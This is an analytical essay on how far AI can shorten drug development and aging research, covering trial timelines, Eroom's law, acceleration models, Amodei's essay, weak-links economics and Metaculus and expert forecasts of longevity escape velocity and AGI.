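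The closest candidate for the first approved AI drug is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the approved rival Sotyktu, and the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it would count as the first AI drug depends on the definition. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) traces it to work by Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger that began around 2016 and relied on physics-based simulation. Sotyktu's maker had also been working on the same target, and Sotyktu's approval in 2022 proved the target's value.

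If the FDA approves zasocitinib on time, its development will have taken about 11 years, almost exactly as long as Insilico plans for rentosertib. An approval would benefit people with psoriasis and be a success for computer-aided chemistry, but it would be poor evidence that AI speeds up drug development.

### Eroom's law

Better tools have disappointed the drug industry before. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues gave the name *Eroom's law* to the long fall in the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. (Eroom is Moore spelled backward, after Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips.) The cost per drug had roughly doubled every nine years, so the number of drugs per dollar after t years was proportional to

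2^(−t/9)

and had fallen about 80-fold since 1950. At that rate an 80-fold fall takes 57 years, so the figure describes the period up to about 2010 and leaves the years since then open.

During the long decline in drug research productivity, combinatorial chemistry (a way of making many compounds at once) improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing a billionfold, according to OpenAI's paper. Someone who knew only those two numbers beforehand would have predicted many cheap new drugs. Today's gains from AI-designed molecules are also in single steps of a long process, and they are much smaller.

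OpenAI attributes the fall partly to specialization. As knowledge accumulates, each scientist masters a narrower field, and nobody sees enough of the whole problem. It is reasonable to hope that an AI trained on the literature of every field could undo some of that. If it did, researchers should choose better targets, and Phase 2 success rates should be the first to improve. So far they haven't risen. Another likely cause of Eroom's law is that new drugs have to compete with effective older ones, and AI can do less about that.

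Recent data are more encouraging but hard to interpret. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reports that the share of drugs succeeding across all phases rose to 10.8% in 2023, the highest since 2018. Its *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reports that Phase 3 success then improved in 2024. For 2025, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes a further gain in productivity, driven by late-stage success, but the IQVIA Institute itself says of the same data that the improvement "was not sustained." The institute's own reading deserves more weight, especially since Roland reports that success rates across the industry were unchanged.

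None of these figures measures drugs per dollar, but launch counts allow a rough check. Companies launched 69 new substances worldwide in 2023 and 79 in 2025. If Eroom's law had held, inflation-adjusted spending would have had to rise by about a third over those two years. The institute describes funding in 2025 as lower than in 2024, so a rise that large is very unlikely, and the old rate of decline has probably stopped, at least for now. However, two years is a short period, and companies paid for the research behind these drugs over more than a decade. Also, 30 of the 79 were launched only in China, whereas Eroom's law was about American approvals.

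AI-discovered drugs can't explain the improvement, because the FDA hasn't approved any. IntuitionLabs cites a count in which they made up only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%, so even a very high success rate among them would hardly change the industry's average. AI may have helped in less visible ways, such as finding suitable patients for trials, but any such effect was too small to stop development times from growing.

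### Shortening trials and approval

OpenAI's paper ends by proposing that governments make medical data easier to use, give universities and national laboratories access to advanced AI, build more capacity for laboratory work and trials, and train scientists to use AI. It also asks for faster permits for computing centers, but not for any change in the rules for approving drugs. Faster permits would help OpenAI's business, and OpenAI sells the kind of AI access that it wants public institutions to have. The paper's account of what slows drug development is more trustworthy than its proposals, because IQVIA's data also show that most of the time goes into clinical trials.

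Of the proposals, more trial capacity would address the delay most directly. Insilico's schedule allows 48 months from the first phase 3 patient, in September 2026, to approval. Enrolling 320 patients takes 26 of those months. The last patient then needs 12 months of treatment, the first results take another month, the application three, and the regulator's decision six. Only the 12 months of treatment cannot be shortened. The company expects to use about 50 hospitals, so each has to find one patient every four months. Using twice as many equally good hospitals could in principle save 13 months without new technology, about as much time as AI saved at the start of the project by Insilico's lower estimate.

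AI might also speed up clinical trials by matching patients to trials and spotting failures early. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could cut clinical timelines by more than 20%. With a median timeline of ten years, that would save more than two years, a larger gain than most of the early speed-ups, but this is a projection rather than a measured result.

The FDA is experimenting with real-time reporting of outcomes and safety signals in two trials, and it planned a wider pilot for summer 2026, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). Reviewers who follow a trial as it runs may be able to agree on the next one sooner, which would shorten the gaps between phases. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency also uses AI in its own reviews, but that turnover among its leaders has made the pace of its plans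 uncertain. Faster reviews can't save much time, since even abolishing the ten-month review would take only 6% or 7% off a path of 12 to 15 years.

Medicine can move much faster in special cases. In early 2025, a team from several institutions developed a personalized gene-editing therapy for an infant in six months. A treatment for one gravely ill child doesn't need a large trial, and doctors can accept risks they would never accept in a healthy person. By contrast, healthy people would take a drug against aging for decades, so even a rare side effect would matter, and the benefit to each person in any one year would be too small to see.

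The eight-year trial of an aging drug described earlier includes three years of recruitment and analysis and five years of follow-up. If more hospitals and real-time reporting cut recruitment and analysis to one year, the trial would still take six years. To shorten the follow-up, researchers would need a surrogate endpoint that regulators trust, or a drug with a much larger effect than anyone has yet found.

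## Models of how much AI can speed up research on aging

No treatment for aging has yet completed human trials, so estimates of how much AI will speed up that work have to come from models. Some people expect a century of progress in biology within a decade, while others think AI might do little more than double the pace. They disagree mainly about how much of the research is waiting, and whether a sufficiently capable AI could make the waiting unnecessary.

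### Compressible and non-compressible time

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, propose a simple formula:

total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is research time that better tools can shorten. It consists of cognitive work, such as designing experiments and analyzing data, and physical work in the laboratory. The assumed speedup from the AI of 2025 is 2x for both. For a future AI that does expert-level research with little supervision and controls laboratory robots, the assumed speedup is 100x for cognitive work and 25x for physical work.

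Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three spent waiting for cells to grow or a disease to develop in an animal. If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, the project takes 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months. With the most advanced AI, the cognitive work takes about a week and the other nine months of laboratory work take 11 days, but the three months of waiting remain. The project then takes 3.6 months, which is 10x faster than the original. Waiting now makes up 83% of the project, up from 8%, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 12x.

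The acceleration factors come from 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications. The gains were either modest (below 3x) or large (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive tasks). Most of the large gains were on narrow tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes each, while human editors take 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, while a person would have needed about half a day for each. But much of the robot's advantage came from working around the clock on 16 samples at a time, which doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In a protein-engineering project, shipping delays and other practical problems limited the measured gain to at most 2x, although the researchers thought continuous operation could raise it to between 15x and 50x. The 25x and 100x figures are therefore reasonable upper estimates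 for single tasks under good conditions, but probably too high for whole projects.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the larger factors would apply to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for generating hypotheses and for running experiments, and all seven who answered said the same about designing experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. They were more open to large gains in administrative work and publishing. This is plausible because much of the delay there is waiting. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. All eight thought that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. The sample is small,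 and having led past projects doesn't make someone an expert on future AI, but these researchers know better than most which steps involve waiting.

### A 12-year program against aging

Suppose that developing one treatment against aging takes 12 years, and that five of them are follow-up, in which researchers wait to see whether treated people stay alive and healthy. The other seven cover everything from choosing a target to recruiting for the final trial. If we generously treat all seven as compressible, the formula gives these totals:

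| Acceleration of the seven years | Total with five-year follow-up | Total with a valid one-year surrogate endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 8 years (1.5x) |
| 2x | 8.5 years (1.4x) | 4.5 years (2.7x) |
| 10x | 5.7 years (2.1x) | 1.7 years (7.1x) |
| 100x | 5.1 years (2.4x) | 1.1 years (11x) |

With five years of follow-up, an AI that does the other work 100 times as fast speeds up the whole program by only 2.4x. Going from 10x to 100x saves less than eight months, so the eight researchers' doubts about extreme acceleration matter much less here than they do for a PhD project. A valid surrogate endpoint matters more, because with one, an AI that only doubled the speed of the other work would finish sooner than a 100x AI without one.

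The 11x in the last row depends on all seven years being equally compressible. If two of them go to recruiting participants and waiting for regulators, and AI only halves that time, the gain with a surrogate endpoint drops to about 6x. Without a surrogate, it drops only from 2.4x to 2x, because follow-up already accounts for most of the total time. If follow-up were shortened, recruitment and regulatory delays would therefore be the next things to fix.

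A single successful program probably wouldn't be enough for longevity escape velocity, which requires a series of treatments. If each round of research has to wait for the results of the previous one, the delays add up:

| Successive rounds | No AI | AI at 100x | AI at 100x, surrogate valid from the start | AI at 100x, surrogate validated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 5.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
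| 2 | 24 years | 10.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 48 years | 20.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

The last column is more realistic than the one before it because nobody has validated a surrogate for aging yet, and doing so would take slow trials. If the first round of trials validated one, every later round could use it. Four rounds would then take 8.3 years instead of 20.3, although the first would be no faster.

The length of a round also determines how effective each treatment has to be. To keep people at escape velocity, each round must shift survival by at least as many years as the round takes. Assuming the Gompertz slope of 0.09 and no other medical progress, each new treatment would have to cut death rates, on top of the effects of earlier treatments, by 66% with 12-year rounds, 37% with 5.1-year rounds, and 9% with 1.1-year rounds. Faster research would therefore bring escape velocity closer even if AI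 never designed a better drug than people can, as long as patients received each treatment promptly.

### The case for a century of biology in a decade

The best-known argument for much faster progress is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicts that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It could direct laboratory equipment and human staff, so it would do a biologist's whole job, including the experiments.

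Amodei thinks intelligence can remove only some obstacles to progress. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much extra intelligence would help if other inputs stayed the same. An air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws on clinical trials, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around some of these over time, for example by finding cell experiments that can replace slower animal experiments.

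His first premise is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these account for more than half of all progress. His second premise is that a shortage of talent slows these discoveries. As evidence, he notes that the same few scientists often make several of them, and that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone thought of using it for general gene editing.

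CRISPR is good evidence that smarter researchers could have made a major discovery sooner. It is weaker evidence that they could have produced treatments sooner, since regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy 11 years after scientists demonstrated the technique. The example also reflects a selection effect, because people remember the neglected ideas that turned out to work. Many bad ideas probably looked just as promising at the time, and researchers needed experiments to tell the good ones from the bad.

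The third premise is that most discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could work on them in parallel. Amodei limits his estimate to an acceleration of about 10x because some discoveries do depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. He is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent if research has a fixed delay that AI can't remove, but almost no limit on how much work can be done in parallel during that delay.

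*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for those 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei replies that AI probably will build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. The calculation above supports him on the narrow point of speed, since raising the speedup from 100x to 1,000x would save about three weeks in the 12-year program. A much smarter AI would help more if it could find a way to avoid the five years of follow-up.

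The fourth premise concerns clinical trials. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, and notes that regulators authorized COVID vaccines in about nine months. Trial statistics partly support this. If a drug halved the death rate of 70-year-olds from the first day, a one-year trial would need only about 4,400 participants to show it. But after a year, even a drug that stopped aging completely would leave people only one year younger than they would otherwise have been. Detecting that advantage in a one-year trial would take more than 200,000 people, even if they had the full advantage from the start. The premise therefore holds for treatments that quickly reverse existing damage, but it takes years to detect the benefit of a treatment that only prevents further damage, however well it works.

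Amodei then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling "on trend" for a compressed century. This is the weakest step in his argument, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths and can't be repeated. Death rates in old age have fallen by about 1.5% a year in rich countries, and a century at that pace would extend survival by only about 17 years. On the Gompertz model, raising lifespan from 80 to 150 would require death rates to fall by about 99.8%. Amodei acknowledges that slowing aging would need different methods, and cites drugs that have extended maximum lifespan in rats by 25% to 50%. These results show that aging in rats is malleable, but they don't establish a trend in humans.

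Even without doubling lifespan, a tenfold acceleration would produce 17 years of gains in a decade. That is 1.7 years per calendar year, more than escape velocity requires for as long as the pace lasted. If progress in reducing old-age mortality sped up by only 2.4x, as in the 12-year program, the gain would be 0.4 years per calendar year. Whether AI leads to escape velocity could therefore depend on whether the true acceleration is closer to 2x or 10x.

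Learning that a treatment has worked may also take longer than developing it. Amodei notes that humanity could double the lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

### Growth in research effort

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The report estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year AI companies get ten times as much work from the same amount of computing and use 2.5 times as much computing to run their models. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches that of all human researchers, total effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

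Research progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easy ideas run out and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or a little less than one doubling a year. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year and ends up about ten million times as large, enough for more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still about a thousandth of the growth in that scenario.

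This last adjustment is hard to accept for medicine. It lets more thinking make up for a shortage of experiments, but in the formula of Hebenstreit and colleagues, no amount of thinking reduces the non-compressible term. Forethought suggests ways around the shortage, such as reusing old data and putting far more thought into the design of each experiment. These would reduce the number of experiments, which could help a lot, but each one would still have to run to completion.

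Forethought expects drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science. It says that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade even if medicine made no progress, because faster fields would bring up the average. A reader can therefore accept this argument and still doubt that it applies to aging.

### Weak links

Economists have a general model of why a very large improvement in one activity can have modest effects overall. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. He explains this with *weak links*, the tasks that hold back everything else. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

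Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this in a formula for total output Y, where Yᵢ is the output of task i:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would only equal that of the remaining task.

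Jones and Tonetti use a version of this model to simulate the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases, new ideas and automation reinforce each other, but growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

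In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) applies the same idea to research. His work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor suggests that progress in science and invention behaves like a harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. If AI became infinitely productive at half the tasks in cancer research and productivity at the other half stayed the same, progress would only double. He expects experiments to be the bottleneck when ideas become easy to produce.

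The harmonic mean gives exactly the same result as the research-time formula. In the 12-year program, seven twelfths of the work goes 100 times as fast and five twelfths doesn't speed up, so the overall acceleration is

1 / ((7/12)/100 + (5/12)/1) ≈ 2.4

The economists' argument and the biomedical one are therefore the same here, so they shouldn't count as two independent reasons for doubt. Both depend on the share of work that AI can't accelerate, and Amodei is more optimistic about that share.

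The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that people still do, so a good enough robot could take them over. Follow-up is different because it isn't labor, and no machine can speed up a five-year wait to see who dies. Researchers can avoid the wait only by finding another way to learn the same thing.

Other ways of combining tasks give much larger gains. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide science into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They measure scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of the stages, so making one stage ten times as productive does the same for the whole process. This might suit a field where good ideas are scarce and testing is quick, but it doesn't suit the calendar time of a drug program, because the durations of successive stages add up. Agrawal and colleagues also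 warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back overall productivity for a long time, and that the heads of AI companies may be biased toward optimism because it helps them raise money.

Critics of the weak-links model mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts earlier automation, and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. Earlier automation would matter greatly for the economy as a whole, but it would not shorten a trial's follow-up period.

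Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out large medical gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts most of the weak-links argument but suggests that AI's effect on health could matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth. A drug that gave people ten more healthy years could be cheap to make and add little to economic output.

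### Feedback from human bodies

A related objection is that aging research lacks the data and quick feedback that made language models good at writing. Companies could train those models on billions of examples and correct their output within seconds. There is no detailed record of what happens inside millions of bodies over several decades, and privacy rules would make it hard to collect one. If an AI proposes a treatment, its side effects may take years to appear. The objection fits METR's tests, where models have progressed fastest on work that a computer can check.

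Running more trials in parallel could shorten the search for a treatment that works. Suppose one candidate treatment in ten works. Finding the first success would take about 51 years on average if the candidates were tested one after another, at 5.1 years each. Testing 30 at once would give a 96% chance that at least one works. If each trial were large enough to detect a three-year benefit, the 30 trials would need about 153,000 participants, or about 79,000 if they shared a placebo group. There would also be about an even chance that at least one useless treatment looked effective by luck, so researchers would have to repeat the successful trials or set a stricter standard of evidence.

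Parallel trials also weaken the pessimistic conclusion from the 12-year program. If researchers start a new batch of trials every year, the first results take five years, but new results then arrive every year, so the follow-up delays the start of progress without limiting its later pace. This works only when researchers can design each batch without knowing the results of the unfinished ones. Combining treatments is a likely exception, since researchers would usually want to know which drugs work alone before testing them together. Parallel trials are still the most convincing reply to that conclusion because they need only money and volunteers, not a scientific breakthrough.

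A second reply is that simulation could replace many experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave this possibility out of their estimates because its effect is hard to predict, which means their formula could prove too pessimistic. Chinen, in *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, recalls Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis saying that a full simulation of a cell was five years away. Researchers are only now learning to simulate how single molecules fold and interact, and a cell contains millions or billions of such structures. Even a perfect simulation of a cell wouldn't be enough, since aging also involves interactions among organs over decades, and researchers could only check a simulation of those interactions against people who had aged. In the nearer term, researchers could use simulations to reject bad candidates before testing them. If one candidate in three worked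 instead of one in ten, they would need far fewer trials, though each would take just as long.

Better endpoints would shorten trials. Amodei guesses that the most important missing piece may be a biomarker of aging that resists Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target. Capable AI would make this problem worse. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the one that most lowered an aging clock's reading would probably find one that lowered it because of errors in the clock. A clock that worked well for a few drugs designed by people could therefore fail for drugs that an AI had optimized against it. Researchers could guard against this by hiding some measurements from the AI during the search and by following early patients for years, even after approval.

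Experiments on aging finish sooner in short-lived animals than in people. Chinen expects some of the benefits of AI and robotics to come from companies that test drugs quickly on mice or on *C. elegans*, a worm that lives a few weeks. An AI could learn from dozens of generations of worms in the time one human trial takes. This would probably teach us a lot about aging in worms, but it would still be hard to transfer the results to humans.

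Replacing organs could avoid much of the problem, because it doesn't require understanding why the old organ aged. Surgeons can see within days whether a new kidney works. Chinen thinks AI could help with surgical robots, but sees less of a role for it in producing the organs. Replacing one organ wouldn't extend life by much. Even eliminating heart disease would add only about a year to life expectancy in South Korea, and a new heart is unlikely to add more. Large gains would require replacing many organs, and nobody can replace an aging brain without losing the person.

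### A simulation with a five-year delay

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum also known as "Immortality or death by AGI", uses a simulation to estimate the survival chances of an American born in 2001. In each run, AGI arrives in a random year, with a median of 2034 based on forecasts from the website Metaculus. Humanity then either survives or dies out. If it survives, there is an 80% chance that AGI eventually leads to a cure for aging, after an average delay of five years. Before a cure arrives, people die at the rates in American actuarial tables.

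The results were:

| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before aging is solved | 1% |

The five-year delay has almost no support. The post's author treats curing aging as a problem that needs a certain amount of intellectual labor, which AGI would make much cheaper. The author says they are very uncertain how much labor a cure needs and how far AGI would speed it up, and chose a simple distribution to avoid adding more parts to the model. They arrived at the 80% chance of a cure "without much thinking about it". A commenter objected that "Running experiments on aging requires people to age".

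The shape of the distribution is a bigger problem than its average. The simulation uses an exponential distribution, in which a cure is more likely in the first year after AGI than in any later year. With a mean of five years, there is an 18% chance of a cure within one year and a 64% chance within 5.1 years, the time that the 12-year program takes at 100x. So in most runs with a cure, the cure arrives before researchers could complete one five-year follow-up. That could happen if AGI came with a valid surrogate endpoint, or if a treatment reversed aging so dramatically that nobody needed a long trial, but the post contains no argument for either. A better model would add a minimum delay for testing that depends on how many rounds the research needs.

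The post also includes a simulation with more conventional assumptions, including a lower risk of extinction and a later date for AGI. These AGI timelines are first described as twice as long as the Metaculus ones, and later as three times as long, with a median of 2056. Counting from 2023, doubling the wait would give 2045 and tripling it gives 2056, so the simulation probably used the tripled timelines.

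The delay doesn't matter much for someone born in 2001. Under the Gompertz model, a woman who is 33 when AGI arrives has less than a 1% chance of dying during one 5.1-year round of research, and about a 4% chance of dying during four rounds, which take 20.3 years. The assumptions about surviving AGI and about whether a cure is possible affect her chances far more than the delay does. The delay matters much more for a woman who is 70 when AGI arrives, because her chance of dying before the cure is about 12% with one round and 67% with four.

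## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The five-year delay in that simulation was one person's guess, but dozens of people have answered a similar question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Late in 2025, the community prediction for *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) was 65%. In *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity* (2020), Metaculus users gave a 92% chance that superintelligence would come first. Their median date for the first country to reach escape velocity was May 2054, according to an October 2025 copy of *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021).

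### What the questions ask

The question about superintelligence dates the two events differently. In an early wording, a therapy leads to escape velocity if more than half of the 70-year-olds who take it within five years of its development are still alive 50 years later. That wording treats a therapy as developed when a person first receives a dose. If ER-100, first given to a patient in April 2026, somehow met the standard, escape velocity would be dated to 2026, although nobody could confirm it before 2076. This backdating favors medicine, which makes the 92% for AI more impressive.

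The survival test is stricter than the usual definition of escape velocity. At exactly escape velocity, a 70-year-old woman's yearly risk of death would stay at about 1.9%, giving her only a 38% chance of living another 50 years. For more than half of such women to reach 120, their yearly risk would have to average less than 1.4%. Some forecasters also disagree strongly with the community figure. In autumn 2024, the question, written by Natalia Mendonca, had a median of 89% but a mean of 79.8%, so a minority must have answered far lower.

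The question about a country requires a "sustained increase of life expectancy of at least 1", meaning one year per calendar year, and one small, rich country would be enough. The question about radical life extension comes from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series whose questions assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. To remove that assumption, readers can multiply the 65% by their own probability that humanity survives, which gives about 59% if they put survival at 90%.

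These forecasts come from few people. Metaculus had only 49 answers on radical life extension in January 2025, when the community prediction was 35%, and 88 when it reached 65%. Some of that rise may have come from newcomers with different views. January was also a low point, between 46% the previous autumn and 50% by February. The February figure appears beside Metaculus' *Will an FDA-approved diagnostic test that predicts individual response to longevity interventions* (2025), where the community prediction was 75% from three forecasters.

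The median date for escape velocity is unstable too. It was February 2058 in autumn 2024, September 2052 in December 2024, September 2050 in September 2025, and May 2054 a month later, although only two people joined the question between the last two dates. In September 2025, Metaculus users put a quarter of the probability before December 2036 and another quarter after 2108. In December 2024, they gave a 15.8% chance that no country would reach escape velocity before the end of 2499. Because the probability is spread over such a long period, a small change of opinion can shift the median by several years, so the difference between 2050 and 2054 means very little.

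### Whether the answers fit together

Users gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would come less than five years after AGI, but their median dates seem to contradict this. In October 2025, their median forecast on Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was October 2033, more than 20 years before their median date for escape velocity.

Combining the probabilities instead of subtracting the medians removes most of the contradiction. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by October 2033, and a 65% chance of producing radical life extension within five years, the chance of radical life extension by October 2038 is at least 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33%. That agrees fairly well with the 25% chance of escape velocity by December 2036. For the chance to reach 50% by May 2054, AGI would have to be 77% likely by May 2049 (0.77 × 0.65 = 0.5), which is believable.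 The match is rough because the calculation ignores extinction and treatments that take longer than five years. Radical life extension also needn't lead to escape velocity, and users gave only a 43% chance that escape velocity would follow the development of effective life-extending therapies.

Another pair of forecasts is surprisingly consistent. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) had a median of April 2062 for the first country to reach 100, and the median for escape velocity was 2052. If Japan's life expectancy kept rising by 0.2 years a year from today's 84.3, it would be about 90 in 2052. If it then rose by one year per year, it would reach 100 in 2062 or 2063.

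But users didn't expect lifespans to increase faster than 0.75 years per year until June 2062, eight years after they expected a country to pass the harder threshold of one year per year. Either the 0.75-year question concerns more than one leading country, or its 72 forecasters have different views from the 142 who answered the other question.

Forecasts on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, have worse problems. *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?* gives a 24% chance that nobody will have developed AGI by then and an 82% chance that AGI will have worked on longevity without making significant advances. These outcomes can't both happen, yet their chances add up to 106%. *Will one person currently alive reach longevity escape velocity?* stands at 48%, but Metaculus users put the chance at 75% by 2108, when many of today's newborns will still be alive. The creator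 of the escape-velocity market warned that its criteria were vague.

Conditional questions can be misleading when their titles don't match their rules. A commenter on Manifold's *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* noticed that the market resolves "yes" only if both things happen. If AGI arrives in 2031, the market resolves "no", whereas a true conditional market would cancel all bets. Suppose traders think AGI by 2030 is 50% likely and would lead to a cure by 2040 in 30% of cases. The market should then trade at 15%, and a reader who took the title literally would mistake that for the chance of a cure given AGI, which is half the traders' actual estimate.

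### When AGI will arrive

Forecast dates for AGI range from next year to mid-century, partly because people define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. The institute also surveys the public and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

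In April and May 2026 the institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote in the same post sets a higher bar, the top human performance. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

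The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. If we include that chance, the total probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Older surveys had similar medians. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists 2061, 2068 and 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, from surveys published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The definitions differ, but the dates have moved surprisingly little.

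Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In early December 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The criteria, which Manifold's question of the same name copies, include a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to tell the AI from a person using text, images and audio. A system could pass that test and still be worse at accounting than the professionals in the panel's definition.

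People at the leading AI companies give even earlier dates. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that the Google DeepMind co-founder provisionally sees a 65% chance of minimal AGI, the lower end of what "AGI" covers, before 2028. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In August 2025 he had said five to ten.

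The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, forecasts a different milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. It exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also devotes a section to the many skeptics.

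| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus users | AI that passes a long Turing test, among other things | 50% by April 2030 |
| Panel experts | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at desk work, at a limited cost | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |

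The panel's definition is the most useful for medicine because it covers nearly everything a biologist does at a desk. It may be stricter than necessary, since an AI could transform drug research even if it were mediocre at unrelated work such as law. The panel answered before METR's report appeared.

A critic made two objections to an earlier panel question, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The first was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and that panelists could not choose "none of these". One of the researchers replied that the question asked only which scenario would match best, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. The objection is now much weaker for software, where the best models complete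 half of some sets of 27-hour tasks, but it is still reasonable for the household robots in the same scenario.

The second, more serious objection was that the institute had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, then reported those shares as probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win with 55% of the vote would answer 55% to a question about vote share, and that answer doesn't show how likely they think a win is. The institute corrected the wording of its report. The AGI question required a direct estimate of a probability and a year, so this mistake doesn't affect the 2050 median.

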